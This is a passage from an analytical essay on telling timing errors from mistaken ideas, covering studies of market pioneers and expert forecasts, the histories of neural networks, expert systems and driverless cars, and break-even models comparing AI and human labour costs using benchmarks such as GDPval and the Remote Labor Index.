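Individual cases can't show how common timing errors are. The best-known count of what happens to the first company in a market is *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993), which covers about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Earlier researchers had relied mostly on surveys of surviving companies, and found that pioneers held around 30 percent of their markets. Golder and Tellis instead used articles and books, written where possible while each market was forming.

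The study identified the first seller in 36 of the 50 categories. Of those pioneers, 47 percent had failed, meaning that the brand no longer sold anything in the category under its original name. Only 11 percent still led the market. The pioneers' average market share was 10 percent with failures counted as zero, and 19 percent among the survivors. Of the companies that led the market during its early growth, only 8 percent had failed. They had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or 5 years in categories that began after the Second World War.

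This fits the idea that being early is dangerous, but it doesn't show that most failures come from being early. Some pioneers probably lost to richer or better-run rivals after conditions were right. Golder and Tellis attribute the early leaders' success to spotting an opportunity and committing large resources to it. They measured market share, not profit, so a brand that disappeared might have made good money first.

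Their figure has a more basic problem when used to judge a failed company. They chose only well-established categories, so every idea in the sample eventually worked. Their 47 percent is therefore the share of pioneers who fail when the idea is good. An investor looking at a failure needs the reverse, the share of failures that had a good idea behind them.

The share of failed pioneers who had a good idea depends on how many bad ideas people tried. Suppose 100 pioneers each try one idea, and all those with bad ideas fail, along with 47 percent of those with good ideas. If 20 have good ideas, about 89 pioneers will fail, and 9 of them, or one in ten, will have had a good idea. If 80 have good ideas, about 58 will fail, and 38 of them, or two in three, will have had a good idea. So the study is consistent with both Andreessen's claim and its opposite.

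### Predictions made before the outcome

It is fairer to test people's judgment by collecting their predictions before the outcomes are known. Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, did this with records from a Canadian center that advises inventors. Its analysts scored each idea on 37 criteria, such as likely profitability and technical risk, and then gave it an overall grade. The researchers later asked the inventors of 559 ideas whether they had sold the product.

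Only 60 of the ideas, or 11 percent, reached the market. The analysts could clearly tell better ideas from worse ones, since 71 percent of those with the top grade reached the market, compared with 1 percent of those with the bottom grade. But 103 of the 148 ideas they encouraged never sold anything. Predicting failure every time would have been right more often, though it would have been no use to anybody.

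The top grade's good record was also based on only 28 ideas. In a second sample, from 1994 to 2001, the analysts gave that grade to two ideas, and neither reached the market. They rated most of the others "doubtful", and about two-thirds of the 40 successes came from the doubtful group.

Reaching the market is a weak test of an idea. Åstebro's earlier study, *The Return to Independent Invention*, found that 60 percent of the 75 inventions that reached the market lost money, while six returned more than 1,400 percent. The advice may also have influenced the results, because an inventor who hears that an idea is hopeless may give up. Adomdza's *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?* reports, however, that many carry on.

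*Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) largely avoided that problem. It studied a mentoring program at MIT in which experienced entrepreneurs and executives read a short summary of each new venture and said whether they wanted to work with it. The founders never learned how many had volunteered. Of 652 ventures, 22.4 percent eventually had regular sales. A venture that attracted one standard deviation more interest than average was 3.8 percentage points more likely to reach regular sales.

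All of that predictive power came from areas such as medical devices, energy and hardware. For consumer websites and business software, Scott and colleagues found no evidence that the mentors could predict which ventures would succeed. The published version, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, which covers 537 ventures and 251 experts, found the same split. One possible reason is that the main obstacle to a medical device is often technical, and an outsider can assess it from a one-page description. It is harder to judge from a description whether people will take to a new website. If so, the advance tests should work best when the missing input is something like weight, speed or price, and worst when it is people's habits.

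Neither group of experts had to separate timing errors from mistaken ideas. A rejected invention still appears as a failure in the Canadian data even if somebody else sold it successfully in 2015.

### Scoring timing after the fact

Bill Gross tried to isolate timing. In a 2015 talk, transcribed by The Singju Post as *Idealab CEO Bill Gross on The Single Biggest Reason Why Startups Succeed*, he said he had scored 100 Idealab companies and 100 others on five factors. Timing came first and "accounted for 42% of the difference between success and failure". The team and its execution came second and the idea third, followed by the business model and funding.

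The 42 percent figure is much less reliable than it sounds. Gross scored the companies by how he "felt" they had done on each factor, and he already knew which had succeeded. His slide gave the five factors 42, 32, 28, 24 and 14 percent, which add up to 140, so they can't be shares of a single total. He didn't explain how he calculated them.

Good timing is easy to find once you know the outcome. Gross credits Airbnb's success partly to the recession, when people needed money badly enough to rent rooms to strangers. If Airbnb had failed, people could have blamed the same recession, because people travel less when they are short of money. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, giving different groups different endings,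 and asked how likely each ending had been. People who had been told an ending tended to rate it as more likely than people who had been told none.

Gross had given a rather different account in Stanford eCorner's *Survive Until the Market is Ready* (2011). He said Idealab had started a number of companies far too soon, and that some succeeded anyway, often because they managed their cash carefully until customers were ready. In those cases money made up for bad timing, yet four years later he ranked funding last. Anyone looking back at a company that started too soon but survived will probably rate its timing as good.

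Timing may still matter as much as Gross thinks. To find out, someone would have to score companies' timing while they were young and then wait to see how they turned out.

### The failures nobody remembers

Survivorship bias is a separate problem that affects which cases people look at. When an idea succeeds on a later attempt, as in Branwen's examples, writers look for its forerunners, but hardly anyone writes about the people behind an idea that never succeeded. Each of the five products in the previous section was included because something like it later found customers, so these cases can show how timing errors happen but not how often.

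Success also changes what people remember about who came first. Golder and Tellis quote a 1960s financial magazine that described Howard Johnson's as the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains" and the "pioneer in restaurant franchising". Most readers now would guess that the magazine meant McDonald's. Trommer's Red Letter, a forgotten light beer, appeared 14 years before Miller Lite was launched in 1975, but many people think Miller Lite was the first.

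A useful sample would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, with the hopeless ideas left in. The Canadian center's archive comes close, because its analysts assessed more than 13,000 projects between 1976 and 2000. Researchers could draw several hundred of the failures at random and check whether anyone has since sold the same thing at a profit. They would need to define "the same thing" beforehand, and the people judging the matches should not know which ideas the analysts had liked. Since independent inventors mostly work on modest products, researchers would need a second sample, of failed venture-backed companies, to test Andreessen's claim.

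Such a study could measure what share of failed ideas had revived within 10, 20 or 30 years, but it still couldn't show what share will ever succeed, because some might revive after it ended. If hardly any ideas revived after 30 years, a backer whose idea had been failing for 35 years would need a much better reason to call it early.

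## AI ideas that waited decades to pay

Neural networks disappointed their backers for most of the 35 years before 1993, but they now underlie nearly all the AI that people use. Expert systems, which follow handwritten rules, sold well in the 1980s before their market collapsed. A car steered itself across most of the United States in 1995, but the public could not hail a driverless taxi until 2020.

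### Neural networks, 1958 to 2012

A neural network learns from examples. It multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and changes the weights when its answer is wrong. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated one, the perceptron, on an IBM computer. After 50 trials it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy, which paid for the work, expected it to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious.

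The perceptron was partly a conceptual error because it had only one layer of adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof that such networks cannot learn some simple distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two lights is on. More computing power would not have helped. Networks with several layers can learn these distinctions, but they need a way to work out which weights caused a mistake. Backpropagation does this by passing the error backward through the layers. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, dates the method to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and the 1980s.

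In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a network to read handwritten digits from envelopes. By the late 1990s, later versions of the network were reading more than a tenth of American checks. This was a real but small business, and most AI researchers still preferred other methods.

A 2012 result changed their minds. Three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a many-layered neural network in an annual contest to label photographs with one of 1,000 categories. With five guesses per photograph, it missed the right label 15.3 percent of the time, while the runner-up missed 26.2 percent of the time. The researchers had trained it for about six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

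*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much computing went into training 123 notable systems. Its trend lines show roughly how much was typical when each of these networks appeared.

| Year | Typical training computation, in arithmetic operations | Training examples in the system described above |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 300 thousand | 50 |
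| 1989 | 60 billion | 7,291 |
| 2012 | 100 quadrillion | 1.2 million |

Between 1958 and 2012, computation grew by between 11 and 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the number of examples grew by more than four. The researchers of 1989 had the right kind of network and the right training method, but they were still short by about six orders of magnitude in computation and two in data.

They could not have closed that gap by spending more money. Gamers paid for the development of graphics cards, and the photographs came from millions of people who had put them on the web, where researchers could hire strangers to label them. The Toronto team also used newer training techniques, so hardware and data don't fully explain its success. Rosenblatt died in 1971, and Google bought the three researchers' company for $44 million in 2013.

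### What researchers thought was missing

Most experts of Rosenblatt's time did not see computer hardware as the main obstacle to AI. In 1970 the British AI researcher Donald Michie described a poll from the year before in which most AI researchers expected machines with general human-level intelligence in 10 to 100 years. *Timing Technology* quotes him as adding that there was "fair agreement that the chief obstacles are not hardware limitations." The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, contained much the same claim.

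Branwen replies that the hardware of the time fell short by at least six orders of magnitude. On the trend from Sevilla and colleagues, the gap between 1969 and the 2012 result was closer to ten. But a researcher in 1969 with a 2012 computer would still have lacked labeled photographs and a widely known way to train many layers. The people polled were right that important ideas were missing. They seem to have misjudged which shortage would last longest, since the main ideas were in place by 1989 and powerful enough computers took another two decades.

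Michie said that Charles Babbage had wasted his money working on a mechanical computer in an "unripe time", when the hardware doomed it. Branwen thinks the same was arguably true of Michie's own research.

Babbage's case is less clear than either of them suggests. Hooker, like many historians, partly blames Babbage's difficulty in getting parts made precisely enough. But in 1991 the Science Museum in London completed the calculating section of a simpler machine he had designed, using only the precision Victorian workshops could achieve, and it worked. For that machine, money and Babbage's quarrel with his engineer may have mattered more than machine tools. Nobody has built his far larger programmable engine, so it is still unclear how much precision mattered for that one.

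Hooker attributes the neglect of neural networks to what she calls the hardware lottery. An idea wins when it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. An ordinary processor handles instructions more or less one after another and fetches its data through a narrow channel. A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, which splits into thousands of small, independent calculations. Graphics chips do such calculations simultaneously because drawing a picture requires it. Hooker cites a 2012 Google experiment that used 16,000 processor cores to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

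People saw the need for such hardware in the 1980s, and some built it. But ordinary processors sped up so quickly that a specialized machine soon lost its advantage. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes $30 million to $80 million and two to three years to develop, and neural networks had no mass market to repay that investment.

Her argument has a weakness, which she partly concedes. Nobody can rerun history with different chips, so the supporters of any losing idea can blame the hardware. She worries that hardware is now holding back capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once, because chipmakers now design for the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models.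 Either design may need only better hardware, or may simply be worse. Small trials on chips that suit them would be better evidence than the analogy with neural networks.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Before neural networks became practical, rule-based programs suited the computers of the day and did well. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported that the program DENDRAL could beat post-doctoral chemists at identifying certain classes of organic compounds. Its stored rules about which molecules are chemically stable let it discard most candidates without examining them one by one.

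Companies turned this approach into a business in the 1980s. They sold finished systems, software for writing new ones, and Lisp machines, computers built to run the programming language most American AI researchers used. A Lisp machine could cost $70,000 or more. The best-known success was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment used to check that the parts in each order would work together. Estimates of its savings ran to $25 million a year or more.

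The market for Lisp machines collapsed around 1987 because ordinary workstations could by then run Lisp about as fast for much less money. Symbolics, the leading manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1993. Like Iridium, it had lost to a rival technology that improved faster than its own. Expert systems also took a lot of work to maintain. XCON grew to about 6,200 rules, and Digital's engineers had to change roughly half of them every year as the company's products changed. XCON saved enough money to justify that work, but many smaller systems did not.

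Japan's government made the largest single bet in 1982, when it began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year program that cost around $400 million. Its planners wanted to build computers that used many processors in parallel to draw logical conclusions, and hoped these machines would translate languages and hold conversations. The engineers built working parallel machines, but hardly anyone outside the project wanted them. *Timing Technology* dismisses the whole project as a boondoggle.

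Hooker correctly lists the project among hardware poorly suited to neural networks, but it also counts against a strong version of her theory. Suitable hardware may be necessary, but it was not enough for rule-based AI, which had custom-built chips, its own programming languages and generous government funding, and still failed to produce a general thinking machine.

People still disagree about whether hand-coded rules were a mistake. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs, and that methods that make good use of more computing power keep overtaking those programs. The history of Cyc supports him. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to write down common sense as rules, and his team entered millions of them over about four decades. Computing power became vastly cheaper in that time, yet Cyc never came close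 to the general intelligence Lenat hoped for. If a lack of computing power had been what held rules back, as it was for neural networks, rule-based systems should have revived too.

Defenders of expert systems can point out that the technology never really went away. Tax software, hospital warnings about dangerous drug combinations and many bank fraud checks all run on rules that people wrote, though few of their users would call them AI. Defenders can also argue that the scarce input was always the labor of writing and updating rules, not computing power, and that language models can now do this work cheaply. The claim that expert systems lacked a complement is fair, and it is too soon to dismiss it.

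The evidence so far suggests that narrow expert systems were a sound idea that came at the right time but was oversold. The belief that enough hand-written rules would produce general intelligence looks like a conceptual error.

### Driverless cars

In the summer of 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles. They worked the accelerator and brakes themselves, and most of the route was highway.

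DARPA, the American military's research agency, then organized a series of races for driverless cars. In 2004 the best entrant covered just over 7 miles of a roughly 140-mile desert course. In 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course, and in 2007 six completed a 60-mile course through mock city streets with other traffic. Google hired several of the leading competitors and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo.

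Confident forecasts followed. Elon Musk of Tesla said in December 2015 that complete autonomy was about two years away, and in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Lyft's president predicted in 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. Ford planned a car without a steering wheel for 2021. Waymo announced in 2018 that it would add as many as 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production, which could provide a million trips a day.

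In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless ride service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, so anyone who had forecast only that such a service would exist somewhere by 2020 was right. The forecasters who missed badly were wrong about scale, because they assumed driverless cars would be widely used as soon as the technology worked.

Waymo operated in 15 American cities in late October 2026, after giving 15 million rides in 2025 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In California alone it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet add up to at least 3,600 cars, about 2,100 of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). If the cars in other states are as busy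 as those in California, Waymo gives around 600,000 rides a week, which is less than a tenth of the million a day it talked about in 2018. Baidu's service in China passed 250,000 driverless rides a week in late 2025.

It is unclear whether any of this makes money, because Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, reports Waymo's results together with those of other ventures. Hong notes that these ventures, including Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026.

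### Why the service came 25 years after the demonstration

The 1995 car needed a person to steer for 52 miles. A driverless taxi has nobody to do that, so its engineers had to make it handle the situations that the 1995 car could leave to a human, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a mattress in the road. Each is rare, but their variety is endless. Michie had warned in 1973 that people underestimate this kind of problem. He argued that chess looks hard because most people play it badly, while finding one's way around looks simple because "every man is a Grandmaster" at it.

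Waymo's self-driving cars still get help from people. Hubbard counts 161,824 occasions between July and September when remote staff assisted a car in California, or about once every 206 miles. One remote worker can help many cars in turn, so the service doesn't need a driver in every car, but these workers are still part of its cost.

Proving that driverless cars are safe takes even longer than making them drive well. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 80 million miles. If a driverless fleet were exactly that dangerous, its chance of covering *n* million miles without a death would be e^(−*n*/80), which falls to 5 percent at 240 million miles. A company would therefore need to drive about that far without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars were safer. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and even at that rate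 the test would take almost two years. Less severe crashes are more common, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles. Waymo reported that its cars had about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had.

A single accident can undo years of work. In October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and GM gave up on robotaxis the following year, after spending more than $10 billion.

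This helps explain why companies open cities slowly. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) describes how the company opened its Dallas service to invited riders in February 2026 and to everyone in August. It still had to test driverless cars on the city's freeways, the kind of road where the 1995 minivan did most of its steering, before it could offer passengers freeway rides. Steering is easiest to demonstrate on highways, but mistakes at highway speeds can kill people.

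The cost of each vehicle also had to fall. A prototype that costs $400,000 with its sensors, lasts five years and gives five rides a day would cost about $44 a ride for the vehicle alone. A $150,000 vehicle that also lasts five years but gives 24 rides a day would cost about $3.40 a ride. Bloomberg's fleet estimates imply that Waymo's California cars average at most about 24 rides a day. So the price of the car is probably no longer the main obstacle. Empty driving may be a bigger one. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars had no passenger for 47.9 percent of their miles in California, up from 41.1 percent a quarter earlier. One possible reason is that Waymo has added cars faster than riders.

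Driverless taxis fit poorly with Branwen's view that latecomers profit. Waymo started first among the big companies and now leads in the United States. Its parent company could afford 17 years of losses, while Ford, GM and Uber all gave up on developing their own robotaxis.

### Reading a demonstration or a failure

The 2012 photograph contest and the 1995 drive were both impressive, but only the contest led quickly to a product. Within a year, Google was using the new kind of network to search people's photographs. The main difference was how much harm a mistake could do. Someone searching for pictures of a dog can ignore the occasional cat, so a search program that is wrong 15 percent of the time is already useful, while a car that steers correctly 98 percent of the time is useless without a driver. The contest was also a better test, because it compared all the programs on the same photographs,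 which none of them had seen before. To judge how soon a demonstration will lead to a product, it helps to ask how often the system fails, how much harm each failure does, and who was standing by to correct it.

Failures are at least as easy to misread. After the 2004 desert race, a reasonable observer could have concluded that driverless cars were decades from finishing such a course, but five did so 19 months later. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report in 1973 that harshly criticized progress in robotics and language processing. According to *Lighthill 1973 Report*, a short history of the affair, his report caused British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, complained that it had forced a "shotgun divorce" between researchers who studied the mind and those who built useful systems.

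Lighthill was largely right that the work would not produce useful results soon. But his report could not show whether the ideas were wrong or the computers were too small, and funders cut back as if the ideas were wrong. When they resumed funding in the early 1980s, they backed knowledge-based systems, the British name for much the same technology as expert systems. The market for that technology collapsed a few years later.

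Whether an idea's results improve as the input it supposedly lacks becomes more plentiful is a better guide to its prospects than any single success or failure. Neural networks eventually showed this kind of improvement. Hooker notes that their scores on the photograph contest's images jumped in 2011, 2012 and 2015 as researchers used graphics chips to train deeper networks. Cyc had decades of cheaper computing and millions more rules, but its backers could show no comparable rise. Somebody judging neural networks in 1993 would have had less evidence, but the digit readers were already improving with more examples and larger networks, which was a better reason to keep funding neural networks than any of Rosenblatt's promises.

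## When AI work becomes cheaper than human work

Cheaper computing reduces only part of the cost of each accepted AI output, because people still have to check and correct the work. A forecaster who extends the trend in computing prices but ignores this human time can predict that AI will become cheaper than human work years before it does, or predict this when it never will.

### The break-even condition

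Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, build this comparison into a model of how AI affects employment. Suppose a task takes a person one hour, at a wage of *w*. An AI system needs *k* units of compute to do it, including retries, and each unit costs *p*. More efficient systems need less, so the model divides *k* by an efficiency figure, γ. Somebody then spends *v* hours reviewing and correcting the result until it is as good as a person's. The firm uses AI when

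*p·k/γ + w·v ≤ w*

The left side is the accepted-output cost. Subtracting *w·v* from both sides leaves *p·k/γ ≤ (1 − v)w*, which means that the compute can cost no more than the wages it saves. Multiplying by γ and dividing by *p* gives the largest compute requirement that still pays:

*k ≤ γ(1 − v)w/p*

Tasks differ in how much compute they need, so an occupation has many break-even dates. As compute gets cheaper, AI becomes cheaper than human work on one task after another, and its share of the occupation's work grows gradually.

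If *v* is 1 or more, the right side is zero or negative. Reviewing and fixing the work then takes at least as long as doing it, and the system would lose money even if compute were free. Esposito and Zhang use the condition to study jobs, but it can also be used to separate timing errors from conceptual errors. Backing a task is a conceptual error if *v* is 1 or more and will stay there. If *v* is below 1, cheap enough compute will make the task pay, so backing it today is at worst a timing error.

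It is hard to know whether *v* will stay there, because *v* depends on the system as well as the task. A more reliable system leaves less to correct, but checking can take a long time even when nothing is wrong. If a lawyer has to read the same 300 pages to check a summary as to write one, even a perfect summary saves little time until the lawyer is willing to trust it without checking.

The model also uses a single wage, but in many offices the reviewer earns more than the person who does the task. If a partner who costs $180 an hour checks AI work that a junior could have done for $60, twenty minutes of checking costs as much as having the junior do the whole task.

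The price of compute also depends on how many firms use it. In Esposito and Zhang's main case, doubling the demand for compute doubles its price unless somebody builds more capacity. A firm's break-even date can therefore come later if other firms reach theirs first and start using AI.

### Turning the condition into a date

If the cost of compute for a task falls at a steady rate, the wait until break-even is

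*years = ln(current compute cost ÷ affordable compute cost) ÷ yearly rate of decline in logs*

The affordable cost of AI work is *(1 − v)w*, where *w* is the wage saved and *v* is the share of it spent on review. The annual rate of decline in the AI's cost, measured in natural logs, is 0.693 if the cost halves every year and 0.105 if it falls by 10 percent a year.

Suppose a task costs $60 when a person does it. The compute for an AI to do it costs $384 today, and a person needs 20 percent of the original time to review the result. Review then costs $12, so the AI breaks even when compute falls to $48, an eighth of its current cost. That takes three years if the cost halves every year and almost 20 if it falls by 10 percent a year.

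| Review time as a share of the task | Affordable compute | Wait if cost halves yearly | Wait if cost falls 30% a year | Wait if cost falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $48 | 3 years | 6 years | 20 years |
| 60% | $24 | 4 years | 8 years | 26 years |
| 90% | $6 | 6 years | 12 years | 39 years |
| 100% | $0 | Never | Never | Never |

Suppose a forecaster expects review to take 20 percent of the time and it actually takes 60 percent. That mistake halves the affordable cost and delays break-even by one year on the fast trend and by more than six years on the slow one. A start-up with five years of funding would comfortably survive the one-year delay, but on the slow trend it would run out of money long before even the forecast break-even date.

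So the same misjudgment matters much more when costs are falling slowly. Forecasters have also often misjudged how fast costs will fall, which is a separate problem. If the cost of compute for the task halves every two years instead of every year, all the waits in the fast column double.

Break-even dates also vary with local wages. A firm that can hire someone to do the same task for $6 can afford only $4.80 of compute with 20 percent review. It would wait more than six years to break even on the fast trend and about 42 on the slow one. The same AI service can therefore save money in Zurich when it still costs more than human work in Manila.

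### Integration costs and scale

Esposito and Zhang mostly assume that a firm can start using AI without an upfront investment. They note that if integrating the system has a fixed cost, the savings, discounted for the time they take to arrive, must cover that cost too.

Suppose a firm in the same example must also spend $240,000 to connect the system to its records, test it and train its staff, and that this setup lasts three years. Ignoring interest, the setup costs a firm with 50,000 tasks a year an extra $1.60 per task, which hardly changes its break-even date. A firm with 3,000 tasks a year pays an extra $26.67 per task, which leaves only about $21 for compute. It therefore waits a little over four years instead of three on the fast trend, and 27 years instead of 20 on the slow trend. A firm with fewer than about 1,670 tasks a year would lose money even if compute were free.

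In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg and colleagues estimated what it would cost American firms to hand visual tasks to computer vision, AI that interprets images. In one example, a bakery employs five bakers who spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checking would save about $14,000 a year in wages, far less than the system would cost to develop and maintain. Across the economy, they found that replacing workers would make financial sense for only 23 percent of the wages paid for vision tasks. Even if costs halved every year, they expected that computer vision would not be cheaper than workers for half of those tasks until 2026.

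The study is best read as a description of the past, because it assumed that a firm would pay to develop a vision system for its own task. A baker can now photograph a sack of flour and ask a general-purpose model whether it looks spoiled for pennies, because the supplier has spread the development cost over millions of users. The bakery doesn't need a machine-learning team, but it still has to decide who takes the photographs and what happens when the answer is wrong.

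*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, shows this effect of scale directly. The researchers identified 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations and asked 3,778 people who knew the work how accurate a system would have to be. When each firm had to pay for its own system, automation was worthwhile for about 11 percent of the pay for those tasks. The share rose sharply when one supplier could serve every firm with the same task. The 11 percent and the earlier 23 percent come from different models, so the lower figure doesn't mean that AI became less economical between the two studies.

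### When automating part of a task is cheaper

Li and colleagues also argue that automating only part of a task is often cheapest. Raising accuracy from mediocre to good may be cheap, but each further improvement costs more and saves less human work.

Suppose a factory pays people $100,000 a year to inspect photographs of parts. A system that reliably handles 80 percent of the photographs costs $20,000 a year, and people inspect the rest for another $20,000, for a total of $40,000. A system that handles 95 percent costs $50,000 and leaves $5,000 of human work, for a total of $55,000. A system that needs no people costs $200,000. The factory should buy the first system, even though the third could replace every inspector.

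Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to estimate how much human work remains. A system that narrows the possible answers from sixteen to two has removed most of the uncertainty, and the model assumes that people decide faster when less uncertainty remains. That assumption is reasonable for sorting images into categories, but it fits less well when the AI produces finished work with a subtle mistake, because the person may have to redo most of the reasoning to find it.

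Li and colleagues describe partial automation as often the long-run result, not just a stage on the way to full automation. That conclusion is less secure than their basic argument. The expensive systems in the example get cheaper too, and if the $200,000 one falls to $10,000, the factory will buy it. Li and colleagues themselves find that when firms adopt a system, it usually takes over most of the targeted task.

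AI that helps with a job and AI that takes it over break even at different dates, possibly many years apart. Waymo's taxis, for example, still rely on remote staff, and automating their remaining work could cost more than paying them to do it.

### GDPval and the cost of checking office work

OpenAI researchers tried to measure these costs in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). They collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on work that experienced professionals had done. One task is to make a diagram showing where a touring band's microphones and monitors should go. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same field compared an AI model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the person's 47.6 percent of the time.

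On average, a person needed 404 minutes for one of these 220 tasks, which would cost $361 at typical wages. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, or $86. The researchers considered an office where someone has the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The average cost is then

*compute + review + (share of attempts that fail × cost of human work)*

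Having a model try a task first, and a human do it if the model fails, is cheaper than human work alone only if the model's success rate times the cost of human work exceeds the cost of compute and review. If review costs $86 and human work costs $361, the model has to succeed about 24 percent of the time even if compute is free.

| Model | Success rate | Apparent saving from compute cost alone | Saving with one attempt, review and redoing failures |
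|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 times cheaper | None, about 11% dearer |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 times cheaper | 1.06 times cheaper |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 times cheaper | 1.13 times cheaper |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 times cheaper | 1.18 times cheaper |

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was by far the cheapest to run, but using it would have raised the cost of the work. If *v* includes redoing the failures, it was about 1.11 for GPT-4o, so AI office work would have lost money even with free compute. Better results brought *v* down to about 0.85 for GPT-5, while the price of compute was already too low to matter much. Someone who called AI office work unprofitable in 2024 would have been right about the models of the time, but wrong to conclude that the idea could never work.

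Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated that the work would be 1.63 times cheaper than human work if the office had GPT-5 retry each task until it succeeded. That calculation assumes every retry has the same chance of success, which tends to overstate the savings, because a model is more likely than average to fail a task it has already failed. The researchers think the estimate instead understates the savings, because people learn to write better instructions and review faster, but nobody measured which effect is larger.

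The result also depends heavily on what counts as good enough. Other experts reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost and rated only about 29 percent of it as bad or worse. Most of the rest was usable but weaker than the person's version. A firm willing to accept everything except the bad work would get usable work from about 82 percent of attempts, and its average cost would fall to roughly $150. An advertising agency might refuse the weaker work, but an office that needs a routine internal memo would probably accept it.

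On the other hand, about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing results were catastrophic, with mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. That is roughly one in 55 of all its attempts. Since the office saves only $54 per task with GPT-5, catastrophes costing about $3,000 each would wipe out the savings if the reviewer missed them all. Reviewers would presumably catch most of them. The calculation also leaves out the terrible mistakes people make and the time offices spend reviewing human work.

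Models have improved a lot since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a score of 84.9 percent for that model, again counting ties with the professional as successes. If review still cost $86, the average cost would be about $141 plus compute, with review making up three-fifths of the $141. Even a model that never failed would make this work at most about 4.2 times cheaper, unless people checked it faster or checked less of it.

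The latest models are harder to compare with people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* put Claude Opus 5.5 first in November 2026, but by a margin well within measurement error. The benchmark includes no human work, so it cannot be used to estimate savings.

GDPval also leaves out some of the human work of preparing a task, because its tasks come with full instructions and all the necessary files. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had difficulty working out what was missing. In an office, someone would have to spend time supplying that information, and the $86 doesn't include that time.

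### Freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index

AI does much worse on complete freelance projects. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of freelancers' past work, including architectural drawings, animations, music and data analysis. They gave AI systems the clients' original instructions and files for 240 projects. Half of the projects had taken a person at least 11.5 hours, and half had cost at least $200. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

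The best system managed that on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent. By October 2026, Scale Labs, which runs the judging, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 percent, a difference of one project out of 240.

By the rule from the office example, a client with a $200 project who tries Opus 5.5 first, and hires a freelancer if it fails, saves money only if the attempt and the checking together cost less than $42.50. For a project at the average price of $633, the limit is about $134, assuming the system succeeds equally often on expensive projects. The Center for AI Safety allowed most models up to $50 of compute per project and Fable 5 up to $150, though many attempts presumably cost less. Still, for a typical project,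 trying AI first could easily cost more than it saves.

Clients can improve these odds by choosing which projects to give to AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* notes that the early successes were concentrated in areas such as sound effects, logos, report writing and data retrieval. AI may have passed break-even long ago for logos, but it has not yet done so for detailed 3D models. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on projects that took people longer, so a project's length is not a useful guide.

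Mazeika and colleagues use their own cost measure, autoflation, which is the percentage by which the total cost of all the projects falls if each one goes to the cheapest method that works. It counts the cost of successful AI attempts but leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of the time spent identifying them. Autoflation is useful for tracking progress, but it will make AI look cheaper than the accepted-output cost does.

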